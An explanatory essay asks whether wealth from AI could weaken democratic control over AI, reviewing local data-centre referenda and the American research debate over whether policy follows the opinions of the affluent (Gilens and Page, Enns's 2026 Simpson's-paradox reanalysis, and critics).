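# Could wealth from AI weaken democratic control over AI?

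## What democratic control over AI means, and how wealth could weaken it

Artificial intelligence (AI) could make a few companies and their owners extremely rich while democracies are deciding what rules those companies should follow. The owners could use their new wealth to resist public control of AI.

Some people who stand to gain share this worry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in a January 2026 essay of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and the outsize political influence they would bring, as Fortune (2026) reported. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy*, predict that AI may worsen the concentration of wealth and power until only "the façade of democracy" remains. Both warnings fit a four-step argument. They are not evidence for it, but evidence can bear on each step.

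1. AI concentrates wealth. Economic models of wages and profits bear on this step, and so do company accounts and national income figures.
2. Wealth buys political influence. Here the evidence comes from research on lobbying and campaign money, and from statistical studies of whose opinions policy follows, several of which found a tilt towards the better-off. One review, *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), analysed 1,163 estimates.
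3. The people and companies with this influence use it against public control of AI. The record of AI politics is the test: who spent money, on what, and what became of the laws in question.
4. Weaker control lets wealth concentrate further. Direct evidence is scarce, because the process would take years. History has to stand in for it, along with theories about when governments need their citizens.

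Each step needs its own evidence. Even if it were proven that rich Americans get the tax policy they want, AI companies might not agree with each other about AI law, or might not care enough about it to outspend their opponents.

Few companies train frontier AI models, which are at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, describes the work as collecting data from around the world, checking and sorting it, designing and training the model, correcting it with human feedback, and then repeating much of this as data and systems age. Only firms with a great deal of capital can pay for that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts five companies that control the large general models on which other firms build their applications. These companies also have few suppliers. According to Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*,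 Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. High entry costs do not guarantee profits, let alone political power, but they do mean that any profits will go to a handful of firms.

Even a great concentration of wealth would not settle whether the public keeps control of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why the available means of correction fail. In a democracy, those means are the tools the public uses to exercise control.

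### The instruments of control

Democratic control over AI is the ability of citizens to decide how AI is built and used, through elections, legislatures, regulators, courts and local votes, and to have those decisions obeyed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control in general as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Citizens whose parliament passes AI laws that companies ignore can set goals but not achieve them, and citizens who rely on AI companies' managers happening to be decent can do neither, even if the results are good.

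A statute can forbid a use of AI or require tests before a model's release. Regulators turn the statute into detailed orders and check that companies follow them, and courts decide whether a company has broken the law or the government has exceeded its legal powers. Elections let voters replace the lawmakers who write the statutes. Companies can also influence the state. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists regulation, antitrust enforcement and taxation as checks that states hold over firms, and lobbying, political donations and the state's reliance on private infrastructure as checks that firms hold over states.

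Local votes in the United States on 3 November 2026 were an unusually direct example of democratic control. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Voters went against data centres in all but one. Five Ohio communities approved outright bans, four more banned sites that use over 25 megawatts of power, and a Wisconsin measure will require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reported that citizens, not elected officials, initiated more than half of the measures.

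Some of these votes were only advisory. In one, nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, opposed council approval of AI data centres (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). In Chin and colleagues' terms, these voters have set a goal but depend on the council to reach it. Control also exists at different levels. A town may decide whether a data centre is built on its land but have no say in what the AI models running there do.

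In the one exception, Harwood in North Dakota, voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centres. That is democratic control too. A public that wants light rules and gets them is in control, so a weak AI law does not by itself show that wealth has weakened democratic control.

### Access is not control

Companies often speak of "democratizing" AI, but they usually mean something other than democratic control. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish four meanings of the term: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, spreading the profits, and spreading influence over decisions about it. Only the last amounts to democratic control. The other three widen access to the technology or its profits, and a public could vote to limit that access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery, which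 directly benefits a small group of researchers but which others could repurpose to find new toxins. If citizens decided to restrict the tool to licensed users, they would be exercising democratic control by reducing access.

Access can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. In early 2023 Meta restricted its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but about a week later the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, leaked onto the internet. Many more people could then run LLaMA, against Meta's decision and without any public body having a say.

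Rehak argues that "democratization" in practice means businesses get broad access to AI while the owner leases it out and keeps control. Rehak also argues that large models can hardly come under democratic control at all, because they need so much capital and organization. This holds for the control Rehak has in mind, in which self-organized communities run or co-design the technology, but not for control by law. Rehak compares large AI models to nuclear power, but governments license and inspect nuclear plants that no community could build for itself.

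Some AI companies run public-input exercises, in which members of the public tell a company how its models should behave. Under this definition, these exercises count as control only to the extent that something obliges the company to act on the answers. Seger and colleagues also note that existing democratic institutions can decide only what happens inside their own borders. Most of the world's people use AI from companies that their own governments did not license and may struggle to regulate.

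### Whose wealth, and whose opinions

Income is what a household receives in a year, and wealth is what it owns minus what it owes, so a founder on a modest salary may hold billions in shares. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, pointed out that polls typically ask about income and not net worth, which leaves almost no data on what the wealthiest 1% of Americans want.

The main American studies of political inequality therefore compare income groups, and by "the affluent" they mean people at about the 90th percentile. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, puts that percentile at a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022 and gives the example of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. These families vote, volunteer and donate to campaigns more than poorer families do, but they cannot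 give as much as the largest donors. Some donor networks of the super-rich, meaning multimillionaires and billionaires, can require yearly gifts larger than the two teachers' combined income.

The affluent and the very wealthy may also want different things. *The 1% aren't like the rest of us* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports on a survey of wealth-holders in the Chicago area, whose average net worth was $14 million. They named budget deficits and government spending as priorities three times as often as unemployment. This is weak evidence about the very wealthy as a whole, because the survey covered only one area and the average respondent was far from being a billionaire. Still, a study of the affluent cannot show what an AI billionaire wants or gets. A billionaire may have plenty of influence even if the study finds that the affluent have no special influence.

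Wealth can also enter politics through organized interests, which are companies, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups that try to shape policy. A company, for example, can lobby from its own budget rather than anyone's personal fortune, whatever its shareholders think. Economists have long expected such groups to succeed in influencing policy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on Mancur Olson, who explained why a few firms with much at stake organize more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake. It also draws on George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. By Stigler's account, a company may welcome strict rules if they suit it better than they suit its rivals.

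Olson's reasoning has less force when the public is paying attention to an issue, which political scientists call salience. AI was quite salient by late 2026. Miller cites a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. But voters who pay attention to a nearby data centre won't necessarily follow the reporting clauses of a federal AI bill, which may matter more to the companies.

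### Getting one's way without influence

Researchers use two main measures of how well policy serves a group. Responsiveness is how much the chance that a policy is adopted rises as the group's support for it rises. Enns gives the usual formula:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

Here β is responsiveness, α measures whether government tends to do more or less than the group prefers, and e is whatever the model leaves unexplained. A β of zero means that a policy is no more likely to pass when more of the group supports it. Congruence is how often policy matches what the group wants, whatever the cause.

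Policy can be responsive to public opinion without being congruent with what the majority wants. A legislature that passed every bill with more than 75% support and no others would be responsive, since popular bills would fare better than unpopular ones, but majorities of 60% or 70% in favor of a bill would lose every time. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) examined 39 policies across the American states and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority's wishes only half the time. Matsusaka (2024) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators, on 33 laws, with how each legislator's own district voted on the same law in a referendum, and found that responsiveness did not reliably predict congruence. A later version of the paper (Matsusaka, 2026) notes that a β above zero shows only that some representation exists.

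Congruence and responsiveness can both be high even when the public has no influence. Suppose a bill would require AI companies to report serious accidents to a regulator within three days, and 80% of the general public and 75% of the super-rich favour it. Legislators listen only to the super-rich, so they pass it. The public got what it wanted, so congruence is perfect. Across many bills like this one, a statistician who looked only at public opinion would find responsiveness too. But the public had no influence, because the bill would have passed even if public support had been 20%. If support among the super-rich fell to 30%, the bill would fail, even with public support still at 80%.

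In the first case, the public gets the policy it wants because a more influential group wants it too, which is called coincidental representation. A group's influence is how much policy would change if its opinion changed and everyone else's stayed the same. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they look for policies on which the groups disagree, and much of the dispute over the American evidence is about how to interpret those cases.

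The political scientist Martin Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, disagreed with Enns about whether influence matters if people get what they want anyway. Enns had argued that middle-income Americans do not revolt because policy typically matches their preferences. For AI, there is a practical reason to side with Gilens. The public and the owners of AI companies may agree for years about fraud or child safety, then disagree about whether a company must delay a profitable model. The public would stop getting the policies it wanted at the point where it most needed control. While the agreement lasts, however, the lack of influence does the public little harm, and anyone who warns about lost control has to identify which decisions would have gone differently.

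### What weakened control would look like

The clearest sign of weakened democratic control would be a rule that the public wants over a long period and does not get. In an October 2026 poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. If Ohio's legislature kept refusing to pass one for years, that might be such a sign. The refusal would not be enough by itself, because Lax and Phillips found that state policy conflicted with majority opinion half the time on subjects such as education and law enforcement, where AI money played no part. To support the four-step argument, AI policy would have to conflict with majority opinion more often than that, or someone would have to trace the refusal to the money.

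Such links are hard to establish. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, reports that the European Parliament proposed stronger environmental provisions for the European Union's AI Act, but negotiators diluted them in the final talks between the Union's institutions. It treats this as a reflection of the influence that companies in a concentrated industry can have. That may be right, but those talks exist to produce compromises, and the national governments involved could have wanted weaker provisions for their own reasons.

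Control also weakens when a rule passes but has no effect because the regulator lacks staff or cannot tell whether a company is complying. AI is a likely area for this problem. *Law Proofing the Future* cites Thomas Metcalf, who argues that rapid innovation, the gap between what companies and officials know, and the concentration of resources make high-tech industries especially vulnerable to regulatory capture.

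A decision that moves out of the public's reach is harder to notice. A government that runs its services on a company's computers may hesitate to regulate that company. A firm may keep its strongest models for internal use, where a law that covers only products for sale does not apply. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is a less clear case because elected representatives pass the federal law too. It weakens control if Congress overrides the states' rules without replacing them with anything comparable.

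All of this could happen without a coup. Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for a worse outcome, in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower the majority and the resulting order "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Their routes to it include coups, mass surveillance and corporate capture of government. The four-step argument describes a slow version of the corporate route, in which elections and courts continue but the public's decisions about AI count for a little less each year. Lobbying records and opinion surveys can reveal such a loss, though they are almost useless for predicting a coup. A slow loss also gives voters time to notice and reverse it. It would meet Stead and Hobbs's definition only if the fourth step, in which weaker control leads to further concentration, left voters unable to undo the result, but it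 could do serious harm well before then.

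## American studies of whose opinions policy follows

The best-known evidence that American policy follows the preferences of the better-off comes from a single data set, which the political scientist Martin Gilens built from opinion polls taken between 1981 and 2002. Most of his critics use the same data but dispute what it means. None of this research concerns AI, but it tests the general claim that people with more money have more say over policy, which the second step of the four-step argument depends on.

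### How Gilens measured responsiveness

Gilens collected 1,863 questions from national surveys, each about whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made that change within four years. He dropped the 84 cases in which it made only part of the change, which left 1,779 proposed policies. About a third of them took effect.

Income brackets differ between surveys, so Gilens could not compare them directly. He estimated how support varied with income for each question, and used the estimates at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles to represent the poor, the middle class and the affluent.

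Gilens then tested how well each group's support predicted what the government did. Since a proposal either takes effect or does not, Gilens used a version of the responsiveness formula that predicts the odds of adoption:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × ln(s / (1 − s))

Here p is the probability of adoption and s is the share of the group in favour. Across all the policies, β was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent. Enns quotes these figures from Gilens's 2012 book, *Affluence and Influence*. Gilens had already described the same pattern in *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness* (2005), where the government did respond to the public, but more to people with high incomes.

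These first results could come from coincidental representation, because the groups mostly wanted the same things. The correlation between middle-class and affluent support was 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation between poor and affluent support was 0.84.

Gilens therefore kept only policies with a preference gap of more than 10 percentage points. Only 18% of the policies had a gap that large between the middle class and the affluent. Among these, β for the affluent was 0.47, almost the same as before, but for the middle class it fell to about zero. Even people at the 70th income percentile seemed to have no influence when they disagreed with the affluent. In 2026 Enns argued that keeping only these policies distorts the results through a statistical effect called Simpson's paradox.

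A β of 0.47 means the affluent are far from having total control over policy. With the accompanying α of −0.86, a change has an 18% chance of adoption if 20% of the affluent favour it, 30% if 50% do, and 45% if 80% do. American government is slow to change anything, and the affluent, like everyone else, don't get most of the changes they want.

Gilens summarised the book's findings in *Economic Inequality and Political Power (Part 1 of 3)*, on the political science blog The Monkey Cage. On about half of the policies, including most of those on defence, the environment and family leave, income made little difference to opinion. The affluent were more liberal than other Americans on abortion and school prayer, and more conservative on redistribution, trade and business regulation. Gilens concluded that equal influence across income groups would bring more progressive taxes and stronger regulation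 of industry, but also more prayer in public life and less access to abortion. The finding about regulation is the most relevant to AI, though a gap in opinion about regulating industry in the 1980s is only a rough guide to opinion about AI companies now.

Gilens reported in Social Science Space that policy followed public opinion more closely, and more equally across income groups, when a presidential election was near or the two parties were evenly matched. The middle class never had as much influence as the affluent, but if elections can narrow the gap, voters have some power to correct it.

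### Evidence from legislators' votes

Bartels (2005), in *Economic Inequality and Political Representation*, compared US senators' votes on matters such as the minimum wage, civil rights and abortion with the opinions of their richer, middle-income and poorer constituents. The senators responded considerably more to affluent constituents than to middle-income ones, and the opinions of the poorest third had no detectable effect on their votes.

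This agreement between two methods helped persuade many scholars, but the Senate result has not held up well. Enns points out that Bartels could not rule out equal responsiveness in the House of Representatives, and that Bhatti and Erikson (2011) found no evidence of a difference between income groups when they repeated the Senate analysis with two much larger surveys. Their result does not prove that senators treat their constituents equally, because a real difference in influence is hard to detect when rich and poor constituents hold similar views.

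Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013) used votes rather than surveys to measure public opinion. They compared California legislators' votes on 77 policy issues with how the state's richest and poorest neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals, and did not find that poorer areas were less well represented. Like Bartels, they studied only proposals that legislators voted on. Gilens's method also covers proposals that never reach a vote. Influence could work by keeping proposals from a vote, which voting records would not show.

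### Gilens and Page's test of four theories

Gilens and Benjamin Page added interest groups to the analysis in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), an article that led newspapers to call the United States an oligarchy. They compared four theories. Under majoritarian electoral democracy, politicians competing for votes end up following the average citizen. Under economic-elite domination, people with high incomes or great wealth have most of the influence. The other two theories concern organized interests. In majoritarian pluralism, the struggle among groups produces roughly what the public wants, and in biased pluralism it favours business.

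The middle-class figures represented the average citizen, and the affluent figures represented the economic elite. Gilens had compiled a list of 43 interest groups by taking *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies and adding ten industries. Coders judged each group's position on each proposal, on a scale from strong opposition to strong support. Gilens and Page then counted each strong supporter as one and each weaker supporter as a half, added one to the total, and took the logarithm. From this they subtracted the same figure for the opponents. Because of the logarithm, the tenth lobby on one side adds less to the score than the second does.

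Gilens and Page also corrected for survey error. A loaded question can push rich and middle-income respondents in the same direction, which makes their opinions look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page compared 116 sets of near-identical questions and estimated that such errors produced 17% of the overlap. Correcting for them lowered the correlation between the two groups' opinions from 0.94 to 0.78.

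The table gives each group's coefficient, first when Gilens and Page considered that group alone and then when they included all three. These coefficients can be compared with one another but not with Gilens's earlier ones, which come from a different kind of model.

| Group | Considered alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

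Gilens and Page found that average citizens' preferences, analyzed alone, seem to influence policy almost as much as those of the affluent. When the model also includes the affluent and interest groups, the estimated influence of average citizens is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none. When average citizens got the policies they wanted, it was mostly because they happened to agree with those more influential groups.

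The model accounts for only about 7% of the variation in which policies took effect. Such a low figure is compatible with these groups having real influence, but hard to reconcile with any of them dominating. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that policies opposed by majorities of the poor, the middle class and the affluent still took effect 24% of the time, and policies favoured by majorities of all three did so only 40% of the time. Whether a policy takes effect therefore depends mostly on factors other than the opinions of any income group.

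The result for business groups depends partly on which groups Gilens counted. Business groups had a larger coefficient than mass-membership groups such as unions, but Gilens and Page noted that this was because there were more business groups, and that the average group of each kind had about the same influence. Grossmann and Isaac, in *Oligarchy or Class War?*, compared Gilens's list with an earlier study of the organizations that historians credit with shaping American policy, and found that the list included all of the most influential business groups but only 3 of the 25 most influential advocacy groups.

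### Bashir's simulations

Omar Bashir, then also at Princeton, argued in 2015 that Gilens and Page's method could miss middle-class influence even where it was substantial. When two groups' opinions are so similar, a statistical model may attribute their shared influence to only one of them. Bashir simulated thousands of data sets resembling the real one, but with a true coefficient of 0.41 for the average citizen instead of 0.03. Linear regression estimated that coefficient as close to zero in more than 20% of them.

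In a 2016 reply, Gilens pointed to two errors. First, Bashir had generated a continuous outcome and then converted it into a yes or no, which shrank the true coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30. Second, and more seriously, Bashir had kept only the simulated data sets in which each group's coefficient, considered alone, was close to the one Gilens and Page had reported. This filter removed about 95% of the data sets, and in the rest the mean coefficient for the average citizen was only 0.11. When Gilens reran the simulation without either step, fewer than 1% of the estimates were near zero.

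Gilens was right about Bashir's filter, which came close to guaranteeing the result. Bashir kept only the data sets that matched the real one in the coefficients for each group alone and the correlations between the groups. In a linear model, these almost determine the coefficients when the model includes all the groups. Gilens was also right that similar opinions make an estimate less precise but do not bias it, and the published estimates were precise enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.76.

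Bashir also raised objections that did not depend on the simulation. The data include at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement, each counted as a separate victory for the affluent, though Congress made only one decision. Bashir also observed that when the average American and the affluent were on opposite sides, each group got its way about half the time.

### Enns's argument from coincidence

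In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns accepted Gilens's estimates and asked how much difference they made. Suppose 72% of the middle class and 60% of the affluent want more school funding, while 52% of the middle class and 40% of the affluent want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on each policy, but school funding has more support in both groups. A government that passes the more popular proposals first will therefore start with school funding, whichever group it listens to.

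Gilens's data mostly looked like this example. Even among policies with a preference gap, the correlation between middle-class and affluent support was 0.68. Enns then recalculated each of these policies' chances of passing, giving the middle class the influence that Gilens attributed to the affluent and giving the affluent none. About two-thirds of the new predictions fell within the margin of error of the original ones.

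The same test gave a very different result for political parties. Between 1999 and 2004, when Republicans held most of the power in Washington, β was 0.79 for strong Republicans and 0.10 for strong Democrats. Enns found that policy would have been quite different if the government had followed strong Democrats instead. Being on the losing side of an election seems to have disadvantaged voters more than being middle-class did.

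However, Enns's test is lenient. The margins of error were wide, so a prediction could fall within them and still differ considerably from the original. The level of support for each policy also matters, not just the ranking. In the example, a majority of the middle class wants a higher minimum wage and a majority of the affluent does not. A government that passes whatever has majority support would raise the minimum wage if it listened to the middle class but not if it listened to the affluent.

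Gilens argued that coincidental wins were no substitute for influence, and that the middle class did not win often enough to be satisfied anyway. On policies where the middle class and the affluent differed sharply, the affluent were twice as likely to get the changes they strongly favoured. Enns replied that this comparison covered only 5% of the policies. If the middle class had done as well as the affluent on them, about 20 decisions would have changed in more than 20 years.

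Twenty decisions may still matter a great deal. Gilens's examples of policies the groups disagreed on included the minimum wage and trade with Japan, which affected millions of people. A count of decisions gives a major law the same weight as a minor one, so it doesn't measure how much the middle class lost. Getting their way on a single law about who is liable for harm caused by AI could be worth more to the owners of AI companies than dozens of other victories.

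### When the middle class and the affluent take opposite sides

Branham and colleagues looked for policies on which most affluent Americans took one side and most middle-class Americans took the other. They found 185, about one in ten of the policies they studied. The affluent got their way on 98 and the middle class on 87, a split of 53% to 47% that could easily be due to chance. Among the policies where the two groups' support differed by at least 10 points, the affluent won 56 and the middle class 45.

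The result was close to even, but the way wins are counted favoured the middle class. A group wins when a policy it wants takes effect or a policy it opposes fails. Most proposals fail, and in these disputes the middle class was more often the group that wanted no change. If which group favoured a policy had made no difference to whether it took effect, the middle class would have won about 98 of the 185 disputes and the affluent about 87. Instead, the affluent won about 98 and the middle class about 87.

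Comparing how often each group's proposals took effect is more informative. Branham and colleagues made this comparison for the disputed policies. They also published counts for policies on which the two groups agreed but one felt more strongly, and the table's percentages for those policies are calculated from these counts.

| Position of the two groups | Policies | Share that took effect |
|---|---|---|
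| Both in favour, the affluent more so | 463 | 44% |
| Both in favour, the middle class more so | 515 | 35% |
| Only the affluent in favour | 107 | 37% |
| Only the middle class in favour | 78 | 26% |
| Both opposed, the middle class more so | 344 | 28% |
| Both opposed, the affluent more so | 272 | 17% |

In each pair of rows, a policy was adopted about 10 percentage points more often when the affluent were the group that supported it more. The difference is only just statistically significant for the disputed policies, but a similar one appears among the policies on which majorities agreed. Branham and colleagues infer from this that Gilens and Page's result came mainly from the policies on which majorities agreed, and they doubt that it is good evidence of who wins when majorities disagree. Gilens had argued in 2012 that differences in the degree of support can matter as much as differences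 between majorities, because a strongly supported policy is much more likely to pass than a weakly supported one.

The poor did worse. Policies that the middle class and the poor wanted but the affluent did not took effect 20% of the time, less often than policies that all three groups opposed. Policies that only the affluent wanted took effect 38% of the time. The 20% figure is imprecise because it is based on just 54 policies, but the affluent seem to have been good at blocking what others wanted.

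Over the objections of the middle class, the affluent got 15 conservative policies and 8 liberal ones, including wider access to the abortion pill. Branham and colleagues acknowledge that even small advantages could add up over the years. According to Grossmann and Isaac, Gilens and Page dismissed calculations of this kind because the calculations don't correct for survey error. Correcting for it may change how many policies count as disputed, but it is not obvious that it would turn a modest advantage into domination.

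### Parties that side with different groups

Grossmann and Isaac tested whether any extra influence the affluent have works through the leaders of both parties, as the word "oligarchy" suggests. For each policy Gilens studied, they recorded whether Democratic and Republican leaders in Congress and the White House supported or opposed it. They added the positions of 26 more advocacy groups.

The two parties sided with different groups. Democratic leaders were more likely to support a policy when the middle class and advocacy groups wanted it, and less likely when business did. Republican leaders sided with business on every kind of issue, and with the affluent on economic policy. Both parties' support helped a policy pass, but Republican support helped more. The estimated chance of adoption rose from 42% to 64% as Republican leaders went from full opposition to full support, and from 48% to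 57% as Democratic leaders did. A similar shift among business groups raised it from 43% to 62%. Advocacy groups had no clear effect.

After Grossmann and Isaac accounted for the parties and interest groups, affluent opinion still predicted whether policies were adopted. But when they split the policies by subject, the effect was clear only in foreign policy, a category that also included trade and immigration. More than half of the foreign policy proposals took effect, compared with fewer than 30% of the others. On economic policy, the middle class seemed to have more direct influence than the affluent.

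Part of the affluent advantage may have little to do with money. Presidents can carry out much of foreign policy without Congress, and officials may share the outlook of educated, well-off people without taking orders from them. But if the affluent influence economic policy by winning over Republican leaders, a model that holds those leaders' positions constant will not show that influence. The economic results therefore do not rule out influence by the affluent, but they suggest that it most likely works through parties and business groups.

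The influence of AI wealth may therefore depend on which party holds office. An AI company that wants lighter rules may find one party more receptive than the other. If both parties wanted the same thing from the AI industry, the pattern that Grossmann and Isaac found would no longer protect the public.

### No direct evidence on billionaires

All of these studies use policies that pollsters thought worth asking about. They provide little evidence about exemptions deep inside bills or proposals that nobody dared to make, which may be what lobbyists care about most. If the super-rich mainly influence the details of bills and which proposals get made, Gilens's method would miss that influence.

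The studies also have no separate figures for the super-rich. Gilens and Page suspect that much of the influence they detected belongs to multimillionaires and billionaires, who can afford to give thousands or millions of dollars to politicians. Enns notes that they cannot test this with their data. During the 2015 exchange, he suggested that the truly rich might be getting their way at the expense of both the middle class and the affluent, which would be a more extreme inequality than the one Gilens described. In that case, the middle class could do nearly as well as the affluent while both lost out to the truly rich.

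The best-known attempt to learn what the very wealthy want is a Chicago-area survey by Page, Bartels and Jason Seawright, described in *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013). They interviewed 83 people from roughly the richest 1% of Americans by wealth and compared their answers with the general public's. The wealthy were more conservative about taxes and economic regulation. Only 40% of them wanted a minimum wage high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty, compared with 78% of the public, and only 35% thought the federal government should spend whatever it takes to give all children good public schools, compared with 87%. These gaps are several times larger than most in Gilens's data.

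The wealthy respondents were unusually active in politics, too. About two-thirds had given money to political causes in the past year, and about half had recently contacted a congressional office. People worth more than $40 million seemed to hold even more conservative views, but that comparison involved only a handful of respondents. Page, Bartels and Seawright called their work a pilot study. It supports the idea that great wealth brings distinctive political aims and easy access to politicians, but it did not track whether the wealthy got the policies they wanted.

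## The 2026 reanalysis of the American data

In May 2026 Enns published a new objection to Gilens's central finding, that the opinions of the poor and the middle class made almost no difference to policy when they disagreed with the affluent. Enns argues that Gilens got this result because he kept only policies with a preference gap between income groups, which created a statistical illusion called Simpson's paradox. More than 8,250 academic works cite Gilens's research and his work with Page, and other scholars have used the same method to study European countries and to compare men with women.

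### How a preference gap can hide influence

Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern that holds within each part of a data set disappears or reverses in the combined data. The table gives an invented example of how this could happen with public opinion. Each row stands for many similar proposals.

| Who liked the proposals more | Poor in favour | Affluent in favour | Share that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
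| The affluent | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The affluent | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| The affluent | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| The poor | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| The poor | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| The poor | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Among the proposals that the affluent liked more, every 10 extra points of support from either the poor or the affluent go with 5 extra points of adoption. The same is true among the proposals that the poor liked more. But a straight line through all six rows gives only 0.9 extra points of adoption for every 10 points of support from the poor, and 6.4 for the affluent, which makes it look as if the government barely responded to what the poor wanted.

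This happens because the proposals that the affluent liked more are 30 points more likely to take effect than the others at the same level of support from the poor. The poor also support them less, at 40% on average against 60% for the others. High support from the poor therefore tends to go with proposals that are less likely to take effect anyway, which cancels most of its effect. High support from the affluent tends to go with proposals that already have better chances, so their influence looks larger than it is within either set of proposals.

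Enns found the same conditions in Gilens's data. If the affluent like a proposal at least 10 points more than the poor do, support among the poor cannot be above 90%, and if the poor like it at least 10 points more, their support cannot be below 10%. Keeping only policies with a gap therefore pushes the poor's support down in the first set and up in the second. Proposals that the affluent liked better also outnumbered those that the poor liked better, and took effect more often.

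### Three tests

To test whether this could explain Gilens's result, Enns simulated 1,000 data sets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, with a coefficient of 0.164 each. The simulated opinions had the same averages, range and overlap as the real ones. He then analysed them as Gilens had, keeping only policies with a gap between the two groups' opinions and looking at one income group at a time. The typical estimate was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to Gilens's own estimates of 0.02 and 0.46. Gilens's method could therefore have produced nearly the same results even if the two groups had equal influence.

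Two details make the simulation less dramatic than it sounds. A model that includes only one group also picks up some of the other group's influence, so without the paradox the estimates would have been about 0.3, not 0.164. And "equal influence" means only that extra support from either group counts the same. To match the real data, Enns also gave proposals that the affluent liked more a separate advantage, which more than tripled their odds of taking effect.

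In the second test, which used matching, Enns removed policies from Gilens's data until the spread of support was the same for policies the poor liked more as for policies the affluent liked more. Every remaining policy had a preference gap, and the two groups' opinions were about as similar as before. He repeated the procedure 1,000 times because it chooses some of the removals at random.

For the third test, Enns kept all the policies with a gap but gave the model two intercepts, one for policies that the affluent liked more and one for the rest. This separates the head start from the effect of extra support. The supplement to Enns's article gives the corresponding results for the middle class.

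| Group, and the group it is compared with | Gilens's method | After matching | With two intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poor (the affluent) | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| The affluent (the poor) | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| The middle class (the affluent) | −0.01 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| The affluent (the middle class) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The change in the estimate for the poor is convincing, since both corrections move it from near zero to clearly positive. The evidence for the middle class is weaker. Matching left only 166 policies for that estimate, and the two-intercept model's estimate of 0.25 is not statistically significant, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.59.

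Gilens's method also leads to strange conclusions about other groups. Scholars who applied it to men and women found that women's opinions had no effect on American policy, or even a negative one, although women are more than half of the population and vote at higher rates than men. Even if politicians favoured men, it is hard to believe that a policy was less likely to pass the more women wanted it. With two intercepts, the estimates for women become clearly positive.

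### The model that includes every group

Gilens and Page's 2014 model used all 1,779 policies, including those without a preference gap, so Simpson's paradox does not explain its result. Enns objects instead that the model's famous estimates, 0.03 for average citizens and 0.76 for the affluent, depend heavily on a correction for survey error. Before the correction, the coefficients were −0.93 and 1.66, which Gilens and Page themselves called implausible.

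Enns argues that the correction was too large. Gilens had compared answers to similar questions and attributed the differences shared across income levels to survey error. Some of these differences must be due to chance, and some may reflect what people really think. For example, support for penalties against companies that violate privacy was 13 to 16 points lower when the question mentioned putting the companies out of business than when it mentioned making the violation a crime. People at every income level may have thought that closing a company was too harsh.

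The results depend heavily on which correction is used. When Enns corrected for random error instead, using Gilens's own figures for how reliable the measures were, the coefficients became 0.98 for average citizens and −0.18 for the affluent. Using both corrections gave −10.02 and 11.14, which are not credible. This objection is stronger than Bashir's flawed simulations because it uses the real data and corrections that a reasonable researcher might choose. The published estimates look precise only if one already trusts the correction behind them.

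Still, this is not evidence that the middle class had influence. Enns also tried 3,744 smaller versions of Gilens's correction, and only 12% of them produced a clear positive effect for the poor or the middle class. Another 44% produced a negative effect of the kind Gilens had called implausible, and the rest did not change his conclusion. Only the coefficient for interest groups was stable, staying between 0.45 and 0.55 however Enns corrected for survey error in the 2014 model.

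### Why equal influence remains unproven

Enns warns against concluding, after correcting for Simpson's paradox, that the government listened to the poor and the affluent equally. He ran further simulations in which he varied who had influence, then used matching to remove the paradox.

| Influence built into the simulation | Estimate for the poor | Estimate for the affluent |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups, 0.164 each | 0.30 | 0.34 |
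| Only the affluent, 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Only the poor, 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

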